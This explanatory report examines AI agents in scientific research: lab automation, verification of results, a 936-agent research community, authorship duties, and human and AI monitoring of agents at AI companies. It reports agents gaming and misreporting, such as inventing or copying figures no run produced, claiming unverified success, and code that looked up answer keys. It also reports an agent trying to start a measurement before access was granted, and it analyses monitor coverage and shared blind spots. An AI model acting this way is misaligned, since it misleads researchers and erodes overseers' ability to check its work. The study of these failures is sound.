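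A fourth material was much harder to make. Google's Co-Scientist proposed 272 candidate recipes, and the researchers needed 25 rounds of experiments to get a promising crystal. Even then, only 11.5% of attempts to reproduce it succeeded. The researchers traced most of the problem to a leak that let oxygen into the furnace. After they cleaned the equipment, replaced the seals and improved maintenance, the success rate rose to 68%. They still haven't confirmed that the crystal is the material they wanted.

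An agent that abandons any recipe after three failures in a row would abandon this one 69% of the time with the leaking furnace (0.885³), but only 3% of the time with the repaired furnace (0.32³). An agent that sees only success or failure may therefore conclude that a good recipe is bad. Learning from bench results answers King's objection when the data show why a run failed, as the sequencing data did for the DNA strands. Otherwise, a person still has to think of checking the equipment for faults such as leaking seals.

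### Connecting results to hypotheses

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) argue that the path from hypothesis to experiment and back to a revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. The survey by Ding and colleagues supports this concern, because the only externally validated closed loop it includes is CAMEO, a materials system from 2020.

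Zitnik and colleagues propose that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. The AI would continuously review the hypotheses over days to months as results accumulate. For this to work, the record has to include, before each run, what the hypothesis predicts and what result would count against it. After the run, it has to include the protocol version, any departures from the protocol, the material batches, the raw measurements and a decision on whether the run was valid.

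Deciding whether an experiment was valid is easy to neglect, because a broken experiment can look like evidence against a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true, and a working test is positive 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A negative result lowers the hypothesis's chance of being true to about 10%. But if half of all runs fail unnoticed and come out negative, the same result lowers it only to 22%. An agent that doesn't know about the failures will give up on good hypotheses too soon.

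*AI for Science in Space* separates negative results from invalid evidence and operational failures. All three occurred in the RoboChem-Flex campaign. The rejected NMR run was an operational failure. The next run gave a yield of exactly zero, so an operator asked the agent to check the raw spectrum. The agent found a strong fluorine signal elsewhere but no clear peak where the product should be, so the result was probably a true negative. A later run reported a 25% yield but failed the platform's quality check, which made it invalid evidence. The program kept the number out of its statistical model and paused, and the operator decided to repeat the experiment.

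Even a perfect record doesn't help an agent that ignores it. Möller and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and colleagues in which agents performed about as well when the experimental results were randomly shuffled. The agents apparently relied on prior knowledge of chemistry instead of the experiments. A laboratory can test for this by replaying an old dataset, once with the real results and once with shuffled ones. If the agent does equally well both times, it isn't learning from the results.

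Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, built a replay of this kind without the shuffled version. Their agent searched archived measurements of 28 wells for the reaction that produced the most dye, and saw each measurement only after requesting it. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh measurement, while a random order would take 14.5 measurements on average. When it was allowed enough measurements to cover every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one only at its 21st measurement.

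Results can also change how an agent approaches later problems. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes GALILEO, a drug-discovery system that turns the results of several rounds into a reusable design rule. Such a rule should stay linked to the experiments behind it, so that researchers can reconsider the rule if one of those experiments proves invalid.

### Approval, limits and a way to stop

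Someone who has done the procedure should review the protocol before anyone uses it, because they are the most likely to notice a missing step or a stage that can't wait overnight. If a robot will carry out the work, the reviewer also needs to see the exact instructions it will receive, including default settings. Möller and colleagues' agent produced a preview of its first request so that a colleague in the laboratory could check it, but the preview didn't mention the NMR protocol because the agent hadn't set one, and a reviewer can easily overlook that kind of omission.

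A person should then approve the run before it uses any materials. RoboChem-Flex cannot start until a technician has logged in at the site and certified which chemicals are in which vials. When Liu and colleagues measured the dye reactions on a real instrument, the researcher approved the goal, method, permitted wells and number of measurements, and separately switched on the agent's access. The agent could then work within those limits without further approval, and at one point it went almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

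The limits have to be outside the agent's control. Liu and colleagues' agent could not send commands directly to the instrument, because other software checked every request first. That software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 actions. One was an attempt to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on access, and most of the others were duplicate requests or conflicts over the instrument.

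In the same experiment, the researcher wanted to raise the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to change an approved plan, so the change went straight into the database without a new approval. The researcher had asked for this change, but a laboratory should make sure that nobody, including the agent, can quietly change a limit this way.

These checks also don't cover whether an experiment is dangerous. A person has to assess that before approving the experiment, and the equipment needs physical protection that works regardless of software commands, such as a switch that cuts the heating above a set temperature.

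Someone must also be able to stop the equipment. Liu and colleagues' system has an emergency stop, but they have not tested it during a real experiment. A group should try its own stop control with harmless materials before the first real run, and find out what happens to a half-finished reaction. The equipment may not stop immediately; when the RoboChem-Flex agent cancelled a faulty duplicate run, the platform took time to wind down before it was ready again. Remote access helps with a stuck robot, but someone must be able to get to the laboratory to deal with a spill.

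## Checking results, writing them up and answering for them

After an experiment, the researcher has to decide whether the result is right, what it shows and how to report it. Agents can do much of the checking and most of the drafting. But a published claim needs a person who can answer questions about it, and in agentic research that person may have seen only a small part of the work.

### Three kinds of check

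The simplest check is to rerun the same code on the same data and see whether it produces the reported number. A more demanding check is independent reproduction, in which someone else writes new code from a description of the method, or collects new data. Even if the result is correct, someone still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raises a model's accuracy from 88% to 91%. Whether a check reveals a fault depends on the fault:

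| Fault | Rerunning the code | Independent reproduction | Judging the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run produced the 91% | Reveals it | Usually reveals it | Misses it |
| A bug lets the model see test answers | Misses it | Usually reveals it | May reveal it, if 91% looks too good |
| The 91% came from one lucky random seed | Misses it | Usually reveals it | Reveals it if the paper lists the seeds |
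| The old method was badly tuned | Misses it | May repeat the fault | Usually reveals it |
| The paper claims the method works for all models | Misses it | Misses it | Reveals it |

Rerunning the code is an easy and effective way to expose invented numbers. Ding and colleagues describe agents that were asked to reproduce a published result and reported a figure no run had produced, sometimes by copying it from the paper. But rerunning also repeats every mistake in the code, so a rerun for the agent that copied one fly's data would copy the data again.

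Independent reproduction can find such mistakes, but its results are harder to interpret. If one team reports 91% accuracy, that figure depends on how the team split the data, cleaned it and defined accuracy. If a second team gets 89%, either team may have a bug, or the paper may have left out one of these choices. A faulty reimplementation can also score close to 91% by chance, so the teams should compare intermediate results as well as the final accuracy.

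Some faults survive both checks. Ding and colleagues cite social-science experiments that used language models in place of human subjects. Audits of these experiments found that the effects were in the right direction but too large. Every rerun would give the same inflated effect, and new code that used the same models might too. A comparison with real people reveals the problem.

Even a formal proof needs someone to compare the statement the computer checked with the one in the paper. In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) points out a gap between the two statements in OpenAI's preprint on matrix multiplication.

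There is little point in independently reproducing numbers that would not support the conclusion even if they were correct, so it makes sense to judge the claim first.

### What systems release and what others can verify

Ding and colleagues' August 2026 survey examined what the developers of 24 research systems had made public:

| Released or disclosed | Systems |
|---|---|
| At least one point where a person contributes | 21 |
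| Code | 20 |
| Prompts | 17 |
| How they selected the results to report | 16 |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 |

The "verification gap" is the difference between producing a result and letting others check it. A reader can learn from code what a program would do, but not whether the researchers ran that version or how many others they tried. A seed fixes the program's random choices so that a rerun can give the same number. A trace shows which attempts the agent dropped. Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute for a trace, because the agent may take a different route and the provider may have changed the model.

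The count of nine systems with seeds or traces is fairly reliable, since two coders agreed on 90% of judgements about released material. They agreed on only 60% of judgements about novelty checks. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs, so fewer than 20 systems may be usable. The survey covers what developers published about their systems, but a researcher who uses one can often keep and publish a fuller record.

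An agent's own report of success is no substitute for that record. In one experiment the survey cites, a research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but the researchers could not verify any of these claims. The problem went away only when they built in checks that the agent had to pass.

### The society of 936 agents

Many developers use a language model to review their system's output. *A Society of AI Scientists* tested on a large scale how well agents can check one another. The company alphaXiv published the preprint with MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and other institutions on 19 November 2026. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, calls it the broadest test so far of the common view among researchers that agents are good at finding mistakes but poor at finding new insights.

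For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. The laboratories' human operators provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models, produced 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages. בליזובסקי (2026), in *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים*, reports that the topics ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical studies. Most experiments used language models small enough that others could rerun the work.

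The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. Other agents used the saved files to recalculate headline findings and reproduced every claim they tested. This is strong evidence that the agents copied and calculated their numbers correctly, but weaker evidence that the experiments were sound, because the numbers from a faulty experiment would also match its output files.

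In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected their own claims before publishing their studies. They made 32 corrections, often within hours of announcing a result. Nobody knows how many errors they missed, so these figures don't give a success rate. The agents were also willing to report disappointing results. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and negative results received as many citations as positive ones once the community gave both equal credit.

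### Reviewing with and without the code

In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees who read only the text could barely tell broken drafts from corrected ones. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions admitted the limitation. Such an objection would punish authors for being open about limitations. If half the drafts in a batch were broken, it would raise the chance that a given draft was broken only from 50% to 52%.

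Reviews improved when the agents used the code. At one point the referees' computing credit ran out, so the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each:

- a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

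After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees' severity ratings therefore had some value, but a researcher who tested only the major criticisms would have missed almost a quarter of those that overturned a conclusion. Agents can write such scripts with little effort, so the minor criticisms are worth testing too.

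The agents were much worse at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. The agents' own journal flagged about three-quarters of its submissions for overclaiming. Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One plot appeared to show a "collapse" in models' ability to improve themselves, but the data were thousands of error messages from a service that had received too many requests.

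Maier adds that many of the agents used related models and shared blind spots. A second agent from the same model family is therefore a weaker check than its separate role suggests.

### Few new ideas

The preprint compares the agents' work with human research in two ways. In the first, two Gemini models scored 202 agent studies and matching human preprints out of 10, with authorship hidden. The agent studies scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence. The human preprints scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 points higher for significance.

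The agents' overall advantage in rigour over people came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints, so Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) is too general in reporting that the agents produced more rigorous research than people did. The Gemini judges also saw only the text, and text-only reviewers had done badly elsewhere in the same project. They may have rewarded careful wording more than sound research, which would explain why the agents scored well for restrained claims while their own journal found so much overclaiming.

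The second comparison covers continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. It sets 125 agent studies against 166 human papers from major conferences.

| | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

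In most of their studies, the agents only diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves. Human researchers who asked the same questions turned their answers into methods or benchmarks that others could use.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference between typical agent and human work, because the human papers had passed a selection process that favours new methods and the agent studies had not. Still, the human work came out ahead on novelty in both comparisons, and the second gap is large enough that selection may not explain all of it.

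Part of the problem may be how the agents worked together. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on the early leader's approach instead of exploring others. A researcher who wants varied ideas could hide the scores at first.

### What goes wrong in the draft

A draft can mislead readers even if every number in it is correct, for example by claiming more than the data support. Suppose a method raises accuracy by 1 percentage point in an experiment, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +5. An agent might write that the method has no effect, as many did in the 936-agent study. But the data are compatible with a gain of 5 points, so it would be more accurate to write that the experiment found no clear effect.

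The same mistake can happen with positive results. A draft about the Berlin optimizer project could truthfully open with the 8% improvement over AdamW, but many readers would attribute all of it to the agent's new idea, which accounted for only about 3%.

*Survey of AI for Research* suggests that a manuscript's claims should go no further than the strongest check behind them. A researcher who has only rerun the code, for example, can report what the program produced on that data. A claim about language models in general needs tests on several models.

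Drafts can also leave out failed runs. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* is a good example of reporting them. A group of agents worked on four research ideas. Three failed, and the fourth led to a paper that passed both AI and human review at a 2025 conference for AI-written research. Someone who read only the conference paper would learn nothing about the system's failure rate. Failures within a project matter too, because they show where a method stops working and how many chances it had to succeed by luck. Ding and colleagues list selective reporting by research agents as a plausible risk, not one their survey documented, though it would be hard to document without a list of attempts.

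The third problem is that a draft can make the research look tidier than it was. The Berlin pruning agent, for example, came across its correction while trying to repair a different method. A conventional paper might begin with the hypothesis that pruning creates an imbalance among the remaining weights and then confirm it. This would be easier to read, but it would present an observation as a successful prediction. The draft should say how the agent found the imbalance and which later experiments tested it.

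Figures need the same care. According to Ding and colleagues, automatic checks on agent-made charts mostly test whether a chart is readable and plausible, and don't recalculate the plotted values from the data. A researcher can check a few points from each important figure against the output files.

It helps to have the agent list its claims before it writes any prose, with the output file, number of runs and checks for each, so that the researcher can delete or weaken the unsupported ones. The researcher should write the abstract and conclusion, or at least revise them line by line, because most readers will learn from them what the result is supposed to mean.

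### The record a reader needs

The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, guidance from a Harvard institute, recommends attaching evidence to each claim from the moment an agent produces it. This is much easier than reconstructing the evidence after the paper is finished. Together with Ding and colleagues' reporting checklist, it suggests publishing roughly the following:

| Record | What a reader can check with it |
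|---|---|
| The dated plan and any amendments | Whether the measure or decision rule changed after results came in |
| Code, software environment, data version and seeds | Whether a rerun gives the same numbers |
| A link from each number and figure to its output file | Whether anyone invented or miscopied a number |
| A list of all runs and the rule for choosing which to report | Whether the paper shows only the best results |
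| The agent's trace, with the model's name and version | What the agent tried, changed and abandoned |
| The source of the baseline and how much tuning it received | Whether the comparison was fair |
| Where and how the agent searched for earlier work | Whether a claim of novelty deserves trust |
| What people contributed and which parts they checked | How much the result depends on the agent's own word |

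A harness can record only what passes through it, so researchers need to log any changes they make outside it, such as editing a file by hand or running a command in another window. The trace it produces can contain patient data, passwords or other people's unpublished work. The authors may then have to remove some material, or let reviewers inspect it under supervision, and say that they have done so.

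A complete record can be too large to use, since few readers will trace 2,000 numbers back to their files. The authors should add a one-page index that lists each main claim, where to find the code and output behind it, and who checked it.

### Three duties and the journals' rules

Pennock, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue in Frontiers in Genetics that scientists who use research agents have a duty to oversee the agents, disclose what they did, and be accountable for the research.

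Oversight means staying involved throughout the project. Pennock and co-authors recommend treating an agent like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, who will make some mistakes and need criticism. They accept that this makes agents less efficient, but they don't think efficiency justifies giving up rigour or reproducibility.

Disclosure should give the system's name, model and version and state exactly what the agent contributed, including whether it designed or ran experiments. One suggestion is to put this in the methods section, where readers look for information about other research tools.

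After publication, the authors still have to answer questions, share data and code, correct errors and respond to accusations of misconduct, including over text or data that an agent fabricated. United States federal regulations allow a finding of misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even if they didn't intend to deceive. Pennock and co-authors consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output. But they know of no precedent for punishing a scientist for an agent's misconduct, and they want clearer guidance on the difference between recklessness and negligence.

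Journals already require much of this. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* quotes a 2023 statement in which the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) tells journals to ask authors whether they used AI-assisted technologies in producing their work. The Committee on Publication Ethics holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. The preprint server arXiv holds authors fully responsible for their papers' content, however they produced it.

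*AI and authorship* gives more detailed rules, which explicitly cover analytic agents. Authors must state the tool's name, version and provider, when they used it and for which tasks. They are solely accountable for everything they submit and must verify the citations, data, code, statistics and conclusions.

A sentence such as "we used AI to assist with this research" would tell readers very little. A more useful disclosure might be:

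> A coding agent [name, version, dates] chose and ran 40 experiments, wrote the analysis code and drafted the methods section. The authors chose the question and the evaluation, read the code for the two main results and reran both. They did not check the other 38 experiments individually.

The last sentence is the one authors will be most tempted to leave out, but it tells readers which results to treat with caution.

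### What scientists want to keep in their own hands

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences about what they would need to trust agents. Their answers covered validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Many welcomed help with large datasets, code, documentation and administrative work, which would leave more time for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas.

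The researchers wanted to verify more than the final answer. Several already checked AI-generated answers against the original publications, and some worried that a tool would retrieve only studies that supported a favoured hypothesis. Others were concerned about sensitive information. An agent that opens confidential files without permission has done something wrong even if its analysis is correct. Checking the results would not reveal this, but the trace of the agent's actions might.

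The interviews also covered the scientists' own skills. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning techniques they hoped to teach to future students. Another scientist asked whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from producing it. Learning to do the work matters for accountability as well as education, because people who have never done an analysis will find it harder to recognise a bad one.

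The interviews covered only seventeen people, all from an existing research network, so they can't represent scientists in general. Some were excited about faster progress, while others worried about the role of human scientists. The interviews are more useful as a list of things to check than as a measure of opinion.

### Can a person answer for work they could not check?

Rules that make a researcher accountable for an agent's work don't give the researcher the ability to check it. An agent may write more code overnight than a person could read in a month, or use a method the researcher doesn't understand. If the researcher could not have found an error, it seems unfair to blame them for it, and their name on the paper gives readers little assurance that the work is correct.

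*Responsibility is not required for authorship* (Levy, 2024) argues that even before AI agents, there was often nobody who could vouch for a whole scientific paper. In a large medical study, for example, the statistician may not fully understand the hypothesis and the doctors may not follow the statistics. Many human authors therefore don't meet the ICMJE's standard for authorship, which requires each author to contribute substantially to the work, help draft or review the paper, approve the final version and be accountable for all aspects of the work.

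Levy identifies three options for journals. They could drop accountability as a condition of authorship, in which case some AI systems might qualify as authors. They could enforce it strictly, which would exclude many people and leave some papers with no authors. Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution. Levy considers the third option the least disruptive. It would still exclude AI from authorship, but it wouldn't settle who is accountable for the agent's contribution.

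Pennock and co-authors would assign that part to the people who used the agent. They consider the objection that a laboratory head doesn't usually take full responsibility for a student's misconduct. They reply that somebody has to be responsible, and since an agent can't take the blame as a student can, its user must. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay that warns of the same "responsibility gap", especially in medicine. This is a good reason to make a person responsible, but it doesn't explain how that person can do the job well.

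An author might only have to make sure that suitable people or programs checked the work and that someone would investigate any problem, rather than vouch personally for every step. Levy considers this reading of the ICMJE's rule and rejects it as too weak, because a research coordinator with no part in the science could do the same. But the ICMJE's other conditions still apply, so a coordinator who had contributed nothing else would not qualify as an author. The weaker reading therefore seems workable, provided the authors say what they checked and how.

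Authors can also limit their claims to what they have checked. If a researcher can check only two of an agent's 40 experiments, they can base the paper's conclusions on those two and report the others as unverified leads. This wastes some good results, but it removes much of the unfairness, because nobody has to vouch for work they couldn't check. If a project needs more expertise than one person has, the authors can divide the checking and name who was responsible for each part. The Hastings Center suggests that institutions may need specialists in validating AI-assisted work.

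Authorship is hardest to settle when the agent did almost everything and the researcher only approved the paper. Under the ICMJE's conditions, such a paper might have no eligible author. Pennock and co-authors don't think this justifies listing the agent as an author. They would require people to contribute more from the start or, failing that, to add valuable work afterwards, such as auditing the data or reproducing an experiment. Until someone has done that, the paper falls under the Kempner Institute's advice to treat the results of fully autonomous research as leads to verify rather than findings to report.

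## How much supervision people can give

A researcher responsible for an agent's work can read only a small part of it, especially when several agents are running at once. Supervision therefore depends on the researcher choosing what to check and being able to act on what they find.

### Four conditions

Passi and Singh list four things a supervisor needs: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. Suppose an agent is comparing two ways to train a model. Knowledge means the researcher understands how such agents fail, for example by shrinking the evaluation to save time. Observation means the researcher can see whether this agent has shrunk it. Control means the researcher can lock the evaluation file or redirect the run. Timely intervention means stepping in before the agent spends a day on a meaningless comparison.

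Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation, since a stop button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene and some control, but neglected knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

Supervision also depends on how quickly people act on what they observe. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI where the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A faster alarm would have made little difference, because most of the delay came after the review began.

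Steering happens before the run and depends mainly on knowledge and control. A researcher can forbid a failure only if they foresee it, and the ban is reliable only if software enforces it. Monitoring needs all four conditions at once, while the agent is still acting and may be changing its plan. Audit has no such time pressure, but it depends heavily on observation because the auditor needs complete, readable records. It comes too late to prevent harm, so its main use is to correct results before anyone relies on them.

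Complete records of agents' work are often too long for people to read. Magentic-One is a system of five agents, one of which coordinates the others while they write code, run it, handle files and browse the web. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked it a trivia question about which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read.

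A person can check the answer to a trivia question against a list of birthplaces and a map, without reading the log. Research questions often have no such list to check against. If each of 40 overnight experiments produced a log this long, reading them all would take about 20 hours.

Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker but unreliable. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They recommend that builders show people the few signs that would reveal a serious failure in time to act on it. For a training run, a useful page might show every change to the evaluation files, the number of test examples, the latest scores and the budget spent. A researcher could read that page in two minutes, several times a day.

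### The human bottleneck

Suppose a project takes 100 working days. Execution takes 80 of them, and the researcher spends the other 20 choosing the question, checking the work and deciding what it means. If agents make execution ten times faster, it takes eight days, and the whole project takes 28. The project is then only about 3.6 times faster, and human work makes up 71% of it.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a whole job speeds up when one part of it does:

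S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

Here S is the overall speed-up, f is the share of the original time that gets faster, and k is how many times faster it gets. With f at 0.8, S can never exceed 5, however fast the agents are. The result also depends on what happens to the human part:

| Scenario | Execution (days) | Human work (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1.0 | 20% |
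| Execution 10 times faster | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 | 71% |
| Execution 100 times faster | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8 | 96% |
| 10 times faster, human work doubles | 8 | 40 | 48 | 2.1 | 83% |
| 10 times faster, human work halves | 8 | 10 | 18 | 5.6 | 56% |

Agents could well increase the amount of work people do, because someone has to check what they produce. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and some reported spending more time on tasks when they used Claude. They had to debug and clean up its code, and put extra effort into understanding code they had not written. The models have improved a lot since then, but a researcher still has to understand unfamiliar code before judging it.

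Agents make it much more tempting to skip checks, although the checks are no less necessary. As the last row shows, cutting ten days of human work would have shortened the project by 10% before agents, but shortens it by 36% with them.

Pistillo and colleagues see the same pressure in AI companies, where each step towards full automation brings a bigger speed-up than the last. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. An idle agent can cost very little, so this waiting is a poor reason to stop checking. It is a reason to make requests for input clearer and to group them together.

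A researcher can also direct another project while an agent works. In the example, this would let one person complete up to five times as many projects as before, since each still needs 20 days of their time. To complete more than that, they would have to spend less time on each project, and checking is the easiest part to cut.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a project needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow this gap because agents free researchers from routine work, leave much fuller records than people do, and can be monitored constantly, which human colleagues would not accept. But agents also produce more work to review, and people who no longer do the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Even a team with plenty of time for review may spend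 it on new experiments instead.

Some of the Anthropic employees worried about losing that knowledge. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. It took experience to see what was wrong with it.

### The AI companies' figures

As far as is known, AI companies have delegated more of their research to AI than anyone else. In the August 2025 survey, more than half of Anthropic's engineers said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They mostly handed over tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring, and kept high-level design for themselves.

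A year later the company was measuring delegation on Epoch AI's automation scale. Anthropic also publishes measurements of how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power. Pistillo and colleagues cite these figures from Anthropic, along with OpenAI's latest ratio of agent work to human work:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research that AI "leads" | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
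| Anthropic's AI research in which AI at least "collaborates" | Not given | Over 90% (August) |
| OpenAI's agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 (September) | 5.7 (November) |

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. But 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that none of the research tasks Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy.

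In the OpenAI ratio, an agent workday is eight hours of running time, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery. This makes the ratio easy to misread. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described the September figure as agents doing three days' work for every day of human research.

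Running time still helps estimate how much there is to supervise. At 5.7 agent workdays per human workday, agents run for about 46 hours per researcher workday. A researcher who spent all eight hours reviewing would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent activity. Researchers actually have much less, because they also have to plan, meet colleagues and think.

The companies use AI monitors to search this activity for harmful behaviour, and people see very little of it. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of those, which is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and roughly one in a million of all transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding runs were sent for review.

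These percentages cover only dedicated safety review. Researchers also look at their own agents' results, so it doesn't follow that more than 99.99% of the work goes unchecked. Still, the percentages show that these companies can't rely on people to notice a rare problem by reading transcripts. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers working at 50 a week would need almost two years to clear them. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, though perhaps not fast enough.

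Anthropic has also published how often its live monitoring blocks agents' decisions. According to 杨, the company analysed more than a billion decisions made in August, and the monitoring blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. 杨 notes that this is not an error rate. A low rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything wrong, or that the monitoring missed most of what they did wrong.

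### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside assessment of whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

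METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

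The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later growth look too fast, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

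METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

The amount of code has grown much more than this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The Decoder reports that in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that the model Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower.

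Code increased eightfold, estimated output fourfold and the pace of progress twofold. These figures measure different things over different periods, but we would expect the increases to fall in this order if agents speed up execution much more than the rest of research. People do some of that remaining work, but training runs and computing power can also limit progress.

The public can't tell which of these limits matters most. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that confidential details could help other AI developers.

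Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. METR had seen the evidence behind its conclusion, but readers have to trust its judgement. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

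The access let METR check Anthropic's own account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) goes further, arguing that Anthropic has already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

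### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

When people can't read everything, other agents can do the first review. They can read every transcript without tiring, and they cost little. The Decoder reports that, in a retrospective analysis of past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site, an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible before they reached users. This is useful because the checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, but about two-thirds would still have got through.

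The main weakness is that reviewers can share blind spots, as the 936 agents did. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of errors. If a second also catches 80%, and its misses are independent of the first's, only 4% of errors get past both. But if the second catches only a quarter of the errors the first missed, 15% get through. If the two have identical blind spots, 20% get through, and the second review raises confidence without catching any more errors.

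Using a reviewer model from a different developer should reduce the number of mistakes it shares with the agent, though models that learned from similar text may still make some of the same ones. Giving the reviewer the original brief, the code and the raw data instead of the agent's report probably helps more.

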